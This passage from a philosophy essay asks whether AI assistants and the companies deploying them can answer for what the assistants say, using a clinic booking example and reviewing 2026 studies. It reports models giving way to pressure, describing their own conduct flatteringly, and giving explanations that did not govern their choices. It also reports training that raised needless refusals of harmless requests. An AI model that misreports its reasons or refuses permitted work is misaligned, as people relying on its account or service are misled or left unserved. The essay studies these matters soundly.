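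Yang and Jia then looked inside the models for activity that distinguished true answers from false ones. Just after a model had written a wrong answer, this activity often resembled the activity for true answers, even though the model could supply the facts that refuted it. When they shifted the activity towards "false", the models retracted their answers more than 70 per cent of the time. So the models could retract, but the facts they could supply often had no influence on whether they did. Similarly, a receptionist may know about Tuesday's entry but not be thinking of it when she says "stable". The study left out reasoning models, which correct themselves much more often in their traces.

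### Steadiness and stubbornness

Training an assistant never to change its mind would stop it from capitulating, but that would be worse for the daughter than an assistant that gives way too easily. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found that training can push models in this direction. They measured how often four small models gave up a correct answer under pressure alone and how often they corrected a wrong one after reading a relevant note. In one test, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced how often it gave up correct answers by 32.9 points, but also reduced how often it corrected wrong ones by about 50. Training for both goals together helped but didn't always remove the conflict.

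More capable models show a related pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own. The suggestion came from either the user or a source the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. In half of the cases, the model's original answer was wrong and the suggestion was right.

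| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Claude Opus 5 would look far better on a test that measured only resistance to users. But it also rejected most of what the trustworthy source suggested, including corrections it should have accepted. An ideal respondent would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second, and neither model comes close. Claude Opus 5's resistance to good corrections makes its steadiness on the moral stories less admirable, although a model could be stubborn about facts and still have good grounds for its moral verdicts.

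Shapira and colleagues also doubt that models give way mainly to please people. When they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the user's false belief had about as much influence as before. They think models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. If so, capitulating is harder to distinguish from retracting than it first seems. The daughter may have seen her father this morning, so her word is evidence about his condition. An assistant that gave it some weight would be responding to a reason, but it would be wrong to give the same weight to her opinion of how ill the other patient was.

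The same experiments give some support to the view that models can be moved by reasons, the first condition in step 2 of the argument. Models adopted a source's answer more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. This is the kind of order Fischer and Ravizza look for, in which a stronger reason has at least as much effect as a weaker one. Together with Claude Sonnet 4.6's corrected calculations, this result makes it hard to maintain that no language model ever responds to reasons. However, the filler passages and the false "previous answers" show how easily something other than a reason can influence a model in its place. On a view that allows degrees of responsiveness, current models would differ widely, and the same model could rank high for arithmetic and low for moral questions.

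A better test for the clinic would be the kind Henselmans and colleagues call for, which gives a model a role and lets the people affected accept or reject its concessions. Researchers could have both families write in, each with a good objection in some runs and a merely forceful one in others, and record both what the assistant wrote and whether the appointment moved. An assistant that changed the booking only when the file supported the change would show more than steadiness, but on Darwall's view that still wouldn't mean it owed the daughter a reply.

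## Whether a model's stated reasons govern what it does next

Suppose the daughter's challenge succeeds. The assistant withdraws "stable", gives her father the appointment and explains that patients who are getting worse go ahead of patients who aren't. She will probably expect it to move him up again if he gets worse next month. But it may have moved him for some other reason, such as the length of her message, and its explanation may have no effect on the next booking.

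People also give explanations that don't match what caused their choices. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had mattered when the researchers suggested it might have. In later experiments on "choice blindness", people chose the more attractive of two faces from photographs, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

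A model's inaccuracy about itself can't settle the matter alone, because people can also be wrong about their own reasons and, as Vallor and Vierkant point out, we still hold them responsible. A receptionist may sincerely say that she went by urgency when she really favoured whoever had written most politely, and the daughter can still ask her to justify the booking. Some philosophers think that people do more than observe themselves, because they can make a reason their own by giving it.

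### Making a reason true by giving it

In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer follows the philosopher Richard Moran in imagining a woman who can observe everything in her own mind without error. She could report her beliefs and wishes more accurately than anyone alive, but she might have no more control over them than a telepath has over a stranger's mind. Something would be badly wrong with her that better observation wouldn't fix.

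Moran thinks that people usually find out what they believe by thinking about the subject, not about themselves. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you look at the sky. Your conclusion settles what you believe, and by stating it you commit yourself to its truth. Intentions work similarly. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler told his family that they could estimate his chances of relapsing as well as he could, he might be right, but he would be dodging the responsibility that comes with a resolution.

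Velleman (2000), in *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy*, thinks people want to act in ways that fit their conceptions of themselves, and he cites psychological experiments as indirect support. He starts from the work of the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who, Velleman reports, tried to explain all of personality by a single principle of self-consistency. If Velleman is right, a receptionist who tells a family that she goes by urgency gives herself a new motive to do so.

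McGeer puts more weight on other people. We need to rely on what others tell us about themselves, so we hold them to it, and they learn to adjust both their words and their deeds so that the two match. Someone who fails to match them can retract the claim, apologise, explain or behave differently. On this account, a person keeps her authority to speak for herself even when she gets herself wrong, as long as she can repair the mismatch.

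Moran and McGeer disagree about what counts as bringing oneself to act on one's own conclusions. Moran thinks a conclusion should take effect through reasoning alone. In his view, if you use training or drugs to give yourself a desire, you have inflicted it on yourself. McGeer replies with the example of a novice pilot who knows she should trust her instruments but feels that they are wrong. A warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot can help her act on her own judgment. McGeer also admires Farebrother, a clergyman in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who is in love with the woman his young friend Fred hopes to marry. Farebrother is tempted to let Fred gamble his chances away, and he strengthens his resolve to help by telling Fred about the temptation.

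This defence of human answerability has a limit, because "why did you do that?" is a question about the past. The receptionist's commitment to urgency now doesn't make it true that urgency guided this morning's booking. If she favoured the politest writer, her explanation was false, and the daughter may criticise her for that as well. But the receptionist has also given the daughter a standard to hold her to, and now has a reason to reopen the decision.

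A speaker does not seem able to take on a commitment if nothing it says ever affects what it does. The assistant doesn't need perfect insight into itself, but its stated reasons must be able to affect its conduct. None of the four conditions in step 2 of the argument mentions this requirement.

### Asking models to predict themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can say how they tend to behave. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as discriminating between people, lying under pressure and giving way when a user objects. They tested six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning both on and off, for twelve entries in total.

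Each evaluation measures a rate under many conditions. The one about giving way measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, and each condition is an exam subject. Blandfort and Pawar measured the rates, asked the model to predict them and calculated the correlation, r, between the predicted and measured rates.

| What the model saw | r when asked about itself | r when asked about capable AI agents in general |
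|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The last column is a control, because a model could predict its own behaviour from a general idea of how chatbots behave. In the same way, a receptionist who knows that most receptionists are short with callers on Monday mornings could predict her own Mondays fairly well without knowing anything about herself in particular. The model's predictions were no worse when the question didn't mention the model, so they probably came from a general idea of chatbots.

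Other controls support the same conclusion. Blandfort and Pawar averaged what the other models predicted about themselves from the test questions, and this average matched the target model's behaviour better (r = 0.35) than the target's own predictions did. Giving each model a record of its own rates under other conditions raised its r to 0.19. But an outside model that read the same record reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the record.

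If every model behaved alike, none of them would have anything distinctive to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour the other models didn't share:

share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. With an r_pool of 0.6 and a c of 0.9, the share would be 56 per cent. The share was only about 4 per cent for a test of academic knowledge, so the poor predictions there mean little. In two tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies, it was as high as 97 per cent. The models had plenty to know about themselves in those tests, but their predictions from a description still reached only 0.01 in one and 0.08 in the other.

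Asking models about themselves changed how they rated their conduct. For behaviors where a high rate would be harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower, on average, than that of AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any subject, but it sometimes did. The most capable models weren't detectably better at describing themselves, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out a small advantage.

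On Moran's view, "never" might be a good answer. If the clinic's manager asks a receptionist how often she will give in to angry callers, "about a fifth of the time" would be an odd reply unless she had stopped trying not to. So some of the models' flattering answers might have been resolutions that the models didn't keep, rather than forecasts.

Blandfort and Pawar measured the models' behaviour in separate conversations from the ones in which the models made their predictions, so the models had little chance to keep to them. When a user pushed back, the model couldn't see any earlier statement that it would never give way. The results are good evidence that models' descriptions of themselves don't track the tendencies in their weights, but they don't show whether a model would act differently in a conversation where it had already committed to a course of action.

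### Explaining a single decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked for something narrower and got more encouraging results. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about particular cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether a driverless car should swerve, and had each model explain its answers. Five other models then predicted how the original model would answer about a similar case that differed in one or two features. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

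Suppose the clinic's assistant says the father should go first because he is getting worse. You might then predict that it would make a man of the same age with the same illness wait if his condition were steady. If it does, its explanation gave you some information about how it decides.

Mayne and colleagues measured how much the explanations helped with this formula:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

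If the predictors were right in 80 of 100 cases without the explanations and 87 with them, wrong predictions would fall from 20 to 13, a gain of 7/20, or 35 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11.0 per cent for the weakest model to 36.5 per cent for the best.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people also guessed a "robot's" answer to a follow-up question more accurately after reading its explanation of its first answer. The explanations came from older models such as GPT-4. When models did the guessing, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge but only about 15 for a stronger one, which could already guess more of the answers without help.

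A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if another model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage held even for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write a reasoning trace, so access to a trace can't fully explain it.

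Within these averages, between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and hit the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

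The stated principle didn't govern GPT-5.2's second choice. The sex of the victims probably did, although chance can also play a part because a model's answers are sampled. Mayne and colleagues didn't find that models' explanations generally concealed this sort of bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, for example, their explanations misled the predictors more often if the second case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in sex or race. Still, moral dilemmas had the lowest gain of any subject, at 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diagnosing diabetes.

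### Why both results can be right

A receptionist can often explain why she put one patient ahead of another, and her explanation will help you predict how she would treat a similar pair. She would probably answer much less accurately if you asked how often she gives way to callers worried about their children compared with callers worried about their parents, because she has never had to work that out and couldn't learn it from any single call.

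Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model could in principle report whatever affects its answer to one prompt, because that influence is present in the computation that produces the answer. A rate across hundreds of prompts, however, isn't present in any one computation. They ask models for such rates, while Mayne and colleagues ask about one decision and cases very close to it.

The two studies also use different baselines. Mayne and colleagues mainly compare having an explanation with having none, so an explanation can score well without containing anything that only the model could know. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with outsiders' explanations. Most of the benefit came from having a sensible explanation of the answer, whoever wrote it, as Blandfort and Pawar would expect. The studies still differ over whether models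 have any special knowledge of themselves, but the effect in dispute is a few percentage points.

Neither study shows that giving a reason binds a model to it. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the model answered the second question without seeing the explanation it had given for the first, so a good explanation identified something that would have affected the second answer anyway. The models that did well were therefore a little like the woman who observes her own mind accurately.

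In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model acts when its own written reasoning is in its context. A small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the researchers interrupted it at many points to make it choose. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, and nearly always before the text committed to a move. Much of the apparent deliberation therefore came after the preferred move had settled.

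Yet the text still affected what the model did. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move followed the inserted reasoning. So reasoning can govern a model's next action even if the model didn't produce it for that decision. If the clinic's assistant worked this way, a planted reason could influence its next booking as strongly as the reason it gave the daughter. A person can at least object if she is held to something she never said.

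### Training words and deeds to agree

Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If butter is on the shopper's list but margarine is in his basket, he should change what is in the basket, whereas if the detective wrote down butter, he should correct his record. A statement of intention is like the shopper's list, and an observation is like the detective's record.

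In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) developed a method that can train a model in either direction. They started with models whose behavior often didn't match their statements. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, stated that it would not respond to requests involving discrimination, but it complied when a user asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

Their method has the model state a rule for a type of request and, separately, respond to a request of that type. A jury made up of copies of the model, each told to follow a different school of ethics, scores how well the response fits the rule. The researchers then use the score as a reward. In explanation training, they reward rules that fit what the model already does, which corrects the detective's record. In behaviour training, they reward responses that fit the rule, which corrects the shopper's basket. They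 can also combine the two:

L = λ · L_behaviour + (1 − λ) · L_explanation

Here L is the quantity that training minimises. A λ of 1 trains only behaviour, 0 trains only explanations, and 0.5 gives both equal weight.

The gain in the table measures how much the stated rules helped an outside model predict refusals. It uses the same formula as Mayne and colleagues. A negative gain means the rules made that model's predictions worse.

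| Training | Gain from reading the rules | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 15% |
| Explanations only | 0.81 | Somewhat below 15% |
| Both | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 0.5% |

Behaviour training made the model much safer, but also raised its refusals of ordinary harmless requests from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Its rules became even less helpful to an outsider. Pres and colleagues point out that this kind of training leaves the rules vague, so the model's own jury may interpret them differently from another model. Similarly, a receptionist might promise to see "serious" cases first and keep that promise by her own definition of "serious", but the promise would be little use to a family that didn't know her definition.

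Vagueness was also a problem during training. Without correction, models tended to adopt "be safe" as their rule for every situation, and nearly any conduct can be made to fit that rule. The researchers prevented this partly by making the model specify what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also penalised it for refusing requests that its rule allowed, because a model that says it will refuse everything and then does so is consistent but useless.

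Behaviour training may not teach a model to keep its word. Pres and colleagues trained another version of the model using a judge that assessed its responses without seeing any stated rule. An outside model then read each version's rules and wrote requests that the version should refuse or accept under them. The version trained without a stated rule matched these predictions slightly better than the one trained to follow its own rule. On this test at least, training the model to follow its stated rule had no advantage over ordinary feedback.

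### Keeping one's word and describing a habit

Explanation training is clearly about description. In a simpler experiment, Pres and colleagues taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each biased towards heads or tails to a different degree. For half of the coins, they never told the model what the bias was. It could produce flips with roughly the right proportion of heads but couldn't reliably state that proportion. They then rewarded it for stating a bias that made its own flips likely. If it produced 7 heads in 10 flips, a stated bias of 0.7 would have a log-likelihood of

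7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 ≈ −6.1,

while a stated bias of 0.5 would have one of about −6.9, so 0.7 would earn more. On coins that the researchers had left out of this training, the match between stated and actual bias, measured by R² (where 1 is a perfect match), rose from 0.24 to 0.64. This is a real improvement in self-knowledge, but nobody would say that the model had promised to produce heads 70 per cent of the time and kept its promise.

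Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found evidence that a model trained like this does more than memorise what its trainers want to hear. They trained models to explain which parts of a prompt had affected their answers, using explanations that described how each model had behaved before training. They also penalised the models for changing their behaviour, but it still changed a little. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations of their main model, Qwen3-8B, matched the new behaviour in 63 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the task. When they altered the model's internal activity in ways that changed its answers, its explanations also tended to change to match.

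When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own rates of behaviour, the training changed the behaviour, and the models partly described how they had behaved before. The explanations that Guo and colleagues studied may have matched the changed behaviour better because they were about single prompts. But when training carried no penalty for changing behaviour, those explanations also fitted the old model better than the new one.

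Explanations that change when the assistant's behaviour changes would be useful to the clinic. If an update made the assistant favour patients who wrote long messages, a manager could ask about it and might get an accurate answer. But the daughter could still have a complaint. Suppose a receptionist told the daughter in May that she prioritised patients by urgency, then drifted into favouring long messages, and truthfully said so in June. Both descriptions would be correct, but the receptionist would have broken her word, and the June description would not put that right unless she treated the drift as a mistake.

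Behaviour training comes closer to keeping one's word, because when a model's conduct doesn't match its stated rule, the conduct is treated as the fault. However, the developers' software detects and corrects the mismatch, and the model never sees its stated rule while responding to a request. On Moran's view, this would be a clear case of an attitude inflicted by someone else. McGeer's view allows more outside help, since the novice pilot also relies on a buzzer. But the buzzer supports a judgment the pilot has already made, and Farebrother chose to confide in Fred, whereas a model in training doesn't ask for help in living up to its rule.

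This objection shouldn't depend on whether the model rereads its rule. A reliable receptionist may prioritise by urgency for years without thinking about what she told the daughter. Parents also train children to keep their word, and the promises those children make as adults are still their own. The receptionist counts as keeping her word because, if someone showed her that she had favoured the politest writer, she would correct the booking or admit that she no longer stood by what she had said.

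She might have a good reason to choose the second option. If she told the daughter that patients who never miss appointments go first, she should withdraw that rule when someone points out that very sick people miss appointments more often. Training that rewards a model only for matching its conduct to its rule would push it to follow a bad rule consistently. Pres and colleagues didn't test whether their models would give up a rule for a good reason.

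The clinic could test its assistant more directly. In some runs, the assistant would tell the daughter that patients who are getting worse go first, then fill an appointment where it would otherwise break that rule. In other runs, it would fill the same appointment after saying nothing, or after reading the same sentence in a message from another clinic. If it followed the rule more often after stating it, then stating the rule would have affected its choice in a way that reading it did not. The clinic could then point out a booking that broke the rule and see whether the assistant changed the booking, withdrew the rule or just apologised.

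The clinic could also make the rule effective by adding it to the assistant's instructions for every conversation. The assistant would then read the rule before each booking, including those for families who had never heard of it. The daughter would have better reason to expect her father to move up next month, but that reason would depend on the clinic's decision to keep the rule.

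## Whether a company speaks through its model

If the clinic writes a triage rule into the assistant's instructions, it can hardly deny that the rule is its own. The word "stable" is harder to attribute to the clinic, because nobody there wrote it or read it before the daughter did. Some philosophers think the clinic still said it, because they treat the assistant as a proxy speaker, whose words count as the speech of another person or company. If they are right, the daughter can question the clinic even if the assistant could never answer for itself, and step 6 of the argument has the support it needs.

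### Three accounts of whose words they are

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, discusses programs, such as route planners, that turn data into sentences. In Nickel's view, the machine authors the content and form of a message, but its force (what the words are used to do, such as assert or promise) can trace back to whoever deploys the machine. He compares this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and leaves the details to her. Lisa deals with the shop, but if someone asks her "Why did you buy whole wheat flour?", the question is really for Bart.

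Nickel counts a device as a proxy speaker only if it contributes enough to what is said. A drive-through sign that displays "You are our nth customer" contributes too little, because its designer knows exactly what it will display for any n. Software that produces directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk contributes more, since perhaps no one had thought of those directions before. So the fact that nobody at the clinic foresaw the word "stable" is no objection to Nickel's view. A proxy is useful because the person it speaks for doesn't have to work out every sentence in advance.

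He also describes a navigation system whose engineers take money from a coffee company to send drivers past its shops. The directions are insincere, and the insincerity comes from the engineers. Likewise, if the clinic told its assistant to call patients stable whenever the list was full, the clinic would be lying to families through the assistant.

But Nickel's conclusion is conditional. He thinks responsibility for artificial speech lies with people, with companies or with nobody, and that we may need to assign it if we don't want it to lie with nobody. He imagines an airline whose ticketing software still sells tickets at the old price after a recent price rise. The airline might claim the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. Nickel expects law and custom to partly settle such disputes, so the clinic's responsibility for "stable" may depend on a decision society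 hasn't made yet.

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, try to specify when a proxy's words belong to someone else. A city council's spokesperson can announce that the council approves the money for a bus station even if she voted against it. The announcement is the council's because the council authorised her and she stays within its commitments. If a state taxes income at 6 per cent, it is already committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000. A tax collector who writes to that person turns the commitment into an actual demand.

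Green and Michel doubt that a simple system for sending out speeding fines asserts anything, because it has no representation of the world or of what it is trying to achieve, but they think a more sophisticated machine could assert things as a proxy. Their example is an imaginary police robot that asks drivers why they were speeding, then chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They describe artificial speakers generally as proxies for their human creators, but this robot speaks for the police department that deployed it. A language model's creator and deployer are usually different parties, and the example suggests that the clinic's assistant speaks for the clinic rather than the developer.

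Their condition must limit the kinds of statement a proxy may make, not require each statement to be correct. If the tax collector wrongly demanded $3,500, the demand wouldn't follow from anything the state had committed itself to. It would be strange if the letter stopped being the state's for that reason, since this is when the taxpayer most needs the state to answer for it. Green and Michel also say that an official who falsifies the figures has lied on the state's behalf. On this reading, the assistant speaks for the clinic when it tells families how patients are doing, even if it gets the facts wrong, but not when it gives the daughter its opinion of her marriage.

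van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, reject the idea that a company is the author of whatever its chatbot produces. They think such texts have no author at all until someone makes them their own. If a snail leaves a trail on the beach that looks like "I love you", nobody has declared their love. But if your partner writes "Really! —Elizabeth" next to it, she has. Until someone does the equivalent for a chatbot's text, the company answers only for having made the text possible, much as a publisher answers for giving a writer the means to publish. At best, the company is like parents who apologise for a small child's offensive remark, which doesn't make the remark theirs.

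That seems a reasonable description of someone using ChatGPT to draft an essay. But the clinic sends the assistant's replies under its own name. Elizabeth saw the trail before she signed it, whereas the clinic in effect signs the replies before they are written. People can be held to what they sign in advance. Van Woudenberg and colleagues count an executive as the author of a letter that a secretary composed without any dictation, provided the secretary knows the executive's mind. The clinic may have much less reason to expect the assistant's replies to match its views. But if it put its name to them without checking whether they would, it was careless, and it would be odd if carelessness made it less answerable.

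### A spokesperson, a sign and a letter sent by mistake

The clinic has other ways of putting words in front of people, and they differ in how the words become the clinic's.

| | Who settled the words | What connects them to the clinic | What the clinic can do about a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson | She did, within her brief | The clinic authorised her | Ask what she relied on, then defend or correct the statement |
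| Printed sign with opening hours | The staff who ordered it | The clinic chose it and put it up | Defend the hours or change the sign |
| Letter posted by mistake | Someone drafting a letter that nobody approved | The letterhead | Explain the mistake and withdraw the letter |
| Assistant's reply | Nobody at the clinic | The clinic set up the assistant to reply to families | Check the file, then defend or correct the reply |

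The assistant's "stable" reached the daughter through the procedure the clinic had chosen, unlike the draft letter posted by mistake, which went out because somebody failed to follow the clinic's procedure. And if a patient phones to say that he has received such a letter and the clinic does nothing, he can fairly take its silence to mean that the letter stands. So even on the account of van Woudenberg and colleagues, the clinic could make "stable" its own by leaving it uncorrected after the daughter complained.

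The spokesperson is a closer comparison, but she and the assistant differ in an important way when the clinic asks why they said what they did. She can at least say what she had read, although people are often wrong about their own reasons. The assistant's explanation may or may not reflect how it produced its reply.

### Löhr's objection

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that the proxy view fails for the most sophisticated chatbots. The argument builds on the original responsibility gap, which Andreas Matthias described in 2004 with the example of a lift that learns to adjust to the traffic in an office building. One day the lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. People are normally responsible only for what they could control and could have foreseen. The manufacturer could neither control nor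 foresee the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

Some critics reply that this is just an accident, and that we needn't look for anyone to hold responsible. Löhr thinks this reply doesn't work for speech. If your neighbour promises to mow your lawn and doesn't, he has let you down in particular, and you can complain in a way that a passer-by can't. If he tells you that the bank is open on Sunday, he owes it to you to be right and to have a good reason for saying so. Darwall's account of demands has the same structure. Löhr argues that we can't describe someone as promising or asserting anything without supposing that somebody now owes something to the person they spoke to.

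Löhr accepts that a proxy view explains shopping through a voice assistant. If you ask Amazon's Alexa for chocolate and receive socks, Amazon, rather than Alexa, owes you an apology. But Löhr also imagines a future version that runs the whole household and adapts to its owner. According to the manual, it will take perhaps a year to learn the owner's habits and will make mistakes in the meantime.

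In one example, you tell Alexa to turn the oven on at exactly 6 pm, and you come home to cold food. Amazon would be responsible if it had sold you a defective product, but its technicians find nothing wrong. The machine is still learning, as the manual said it would be, and they can't make it learn what you need. In another example, Alexa promises to buy you a new product when it comes out and then doesn't. If you ask why, Amazon can check whether the program is working, but it can't tell you what led to the failure.

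The argument has roughly these steps.

1. Words such as "I promise" create obligations to the particular person who hears them.
2. The company didn't choose those words, couldn't have foreseen them and may be unable to find out why the machine produced them.
3. So the company doesn't have the obligation.
4. The machine doesn't seem able to have it either.
5. So the hearer is owed something that nobody owes.

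Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap and says it leaves us with a dilemma. Either chatbots don't speak at all, and we have no words for what they do, or we must widen our notion of responsibility to include them, which is the option Löhr prefers.

Löhr's argument targets a slightly different view from Nickel's. Löhr quotes a passage in which Green and Michel, summarising Nickel, describe these systems as speaking for the engineers who designed them. Nickel himself gives the responsibility to the person or company that deploys the system. This affects the oven example, because there was no separate deployer between Amazon and the owner, who bought the machine, installed it and gave it the instruction. The daughter, by contrast, wrote to a clinic that was using someone else's model with its own patients.

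### Being bound by words nobody foresaw

The third step is the doubtful one. A shop that promises to match any rival's price must charge £43.17 if a rival does, even if nobody at the shop had thought of that figure. Löhr could reply that the shop's promise included a rule that set the price, whereas nothing in the clinic's invitation to families determined the word "stable".

Suppose a museum seats a volunteer at a desk marked "Ask me about your visit", and she tells a family that the dinosaur gallery is open until six when it closes at five. The museum didn't choose her sentence and couldn't have foreseen it, and if she has gone home, it may never learn why she said it. But it still owes this family, and not just the public in general, a correction and probably an apology. It could foresee that visitors would ask about closing times and rely on the answers, and that seems to be enough to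 create the obligation.

Löhr agrees that Amazon would have to answer for racist or sexist remarks from Alexa, but Amazon wouldn't have chosen or foreseen those remarks either. Löhr's explanation is that such remarks show the product is defective, and a defective product breaks the company's promise to its customers. But then the company's responsibility depends on what it led people to expect, and an unforeseen remark can disappoint those expectations as easily as a foreseen one.

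In the oven case, Amazon's responsibility depends largely on the manual. Amazon told buyers there not to depend on the machine yet, so it seems unfair to complain about a cold dinner in the second week. If Amazon had advertised the machine as a reliable oven timer, the customer could reasonably expect Amazon to answer for the cold dinner, even if the technicians still couldn't explain why it was cold.

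The clinic has less of an excuse than Amazon. Its assistant's weights don't change as it talks to families, so the clinic can't tell the daughter to wait until the assistant has learned. The clinic also invited families to write in about appointments. A notice under each reply saying that AI can make mistakes would give the daughter a reason to check, but it wouldn't help much if the assistant were her only source of information. It also wouldn't explain why the clinic let the same software fill the appointment.

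A company can invite people to rely on its model for some questions and not others. If the daughter asks the booking assistant whether she should sell her father's house, the clinic hasn't encouraged anyone to rely on the answer. Löhr seems right that the answer wouldn't bind the clinic, though the clinic might still have to explain why its assistant was giving such advice.

Companion apps are a better example for Löhr than ovens are. Suppose a lonely user's chatbot promises to think of him during his operation. The company has certainly invited him to rely on such promises, since it sells them. It can keep the service running and refund his subscription, but it can't think of him on the chatbot's behalf. The company can therefore answer for selling the promise, but it can't fulfill it.

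As for the dilemma, concluding that chatbots don't speak would be less troubling than Löhr suggests. People who say that an automatic door "knew I was there" don't think the door knows anything. Van Woudenberg and colleagues use this example to show that we can talk loosely about machines without misunderstanding each other, and "Alexa promised" could work in the same way. A position between the two options is also possible, and Williams and Bayne try to develop one with their idea of proto-assertion.

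Widening responsibility might not help the person who is owed something, either. If Alexa were responsible for the cold dinner, the owner could complain to it, but Alexa could help prevent another cold dinner only if it could act on the complaint. The clinic's assistant can move bookings, so it might be able to put things right for the father. People would still dispute whether it had accepted an obligation to his daughter by doing so.

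### Choosing to answer

If Löhr is right, a gap remains. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that some people could close it just by declaring that they will answer for the harm, as people create an obligation by promising. Kiener uses "answerability" to mean an obligation to explain oneself to those entitled to ask, which can lead to further obligations to apologise, check on the injured person and prevent a repetition. Unlike Smith's account, Kiener's doesn't require the harm to reflect the answerable person's judgment.

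Kiener contrasts this with a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, who want military commanders to accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener replies that a commander who is at fault already deserves blame, so her acceptance adds nothing. If she isn't at fault, accepting blame doesn't make her deserve it, just as announcing that you are hateful doesn't make you hateful. An obligation to explain is different because people can take on obligations without having done anything wrong.

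Kiener's positive argument adapts David Owens's account of promises. Owens thinks that promises can bind us partly because it is good for people to have some control over what others owe them. If you promise to drive me to the station, I can hold you to it or let you off. Kiener says that people who have suffered harm have a similar interest in somebody owing them an explanation, because it gives them a say in what happens next instead of leaving them to be handled as an insurance claim. If the manager took on this obligation, the daughter could insist on a full account of what went wrong or say that a corrected booking was enough.

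Kiener restricts such a declaration to people involved in developing or using the system, because someone with no connection to it who offered to answer for the father's appointment might only insult the family. The manager is closer to the harm than the developer's engineers, though the engineers may have contributed more to it.

The obvious weakness is that the people involved might decline. Kiener criticizes a version of Champagne and Tonkens's proposal for this, because it leaves commanders free to refuse and so would close the gap only if they happened to accept. The same criticism applies to his own view, and he grants that such declarations may have limited effect. Step 5 of the argument is that someone must answer, which doesn't follow from the fact that someone could choose to.

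Kiener's later article, *AI and Responsibility*, removes the element of choice. It holds people answerable if they cause a harm that they had an obligation to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener bases this on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be behaving terribly if he told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Applied to AI, the principle makes many people answerable, including engineers, testers, compliance officers and users, so Kiener describes an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. But the daughter might not be much better off if each of them referred her to the others.

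### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, also thinks that people sometimes have to take responsibility for things that aren't their fault. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap. We expect his parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only told the boy off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would have misunderstood something about being parents.

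Goetze explains this with moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. The parents have done a lot to shape the boy, and developers likewise shape a system by choosing its training data, deciding what to reward and judging when the training has gone well enough. They may not be to blame when the system harms someone, but Goetze thinks they ought to apologise, help the injured people make sense of what happened, and change the system or the way they build such systems. Whoever deployed the system is also entangled with it, because they chose what it would be used for.

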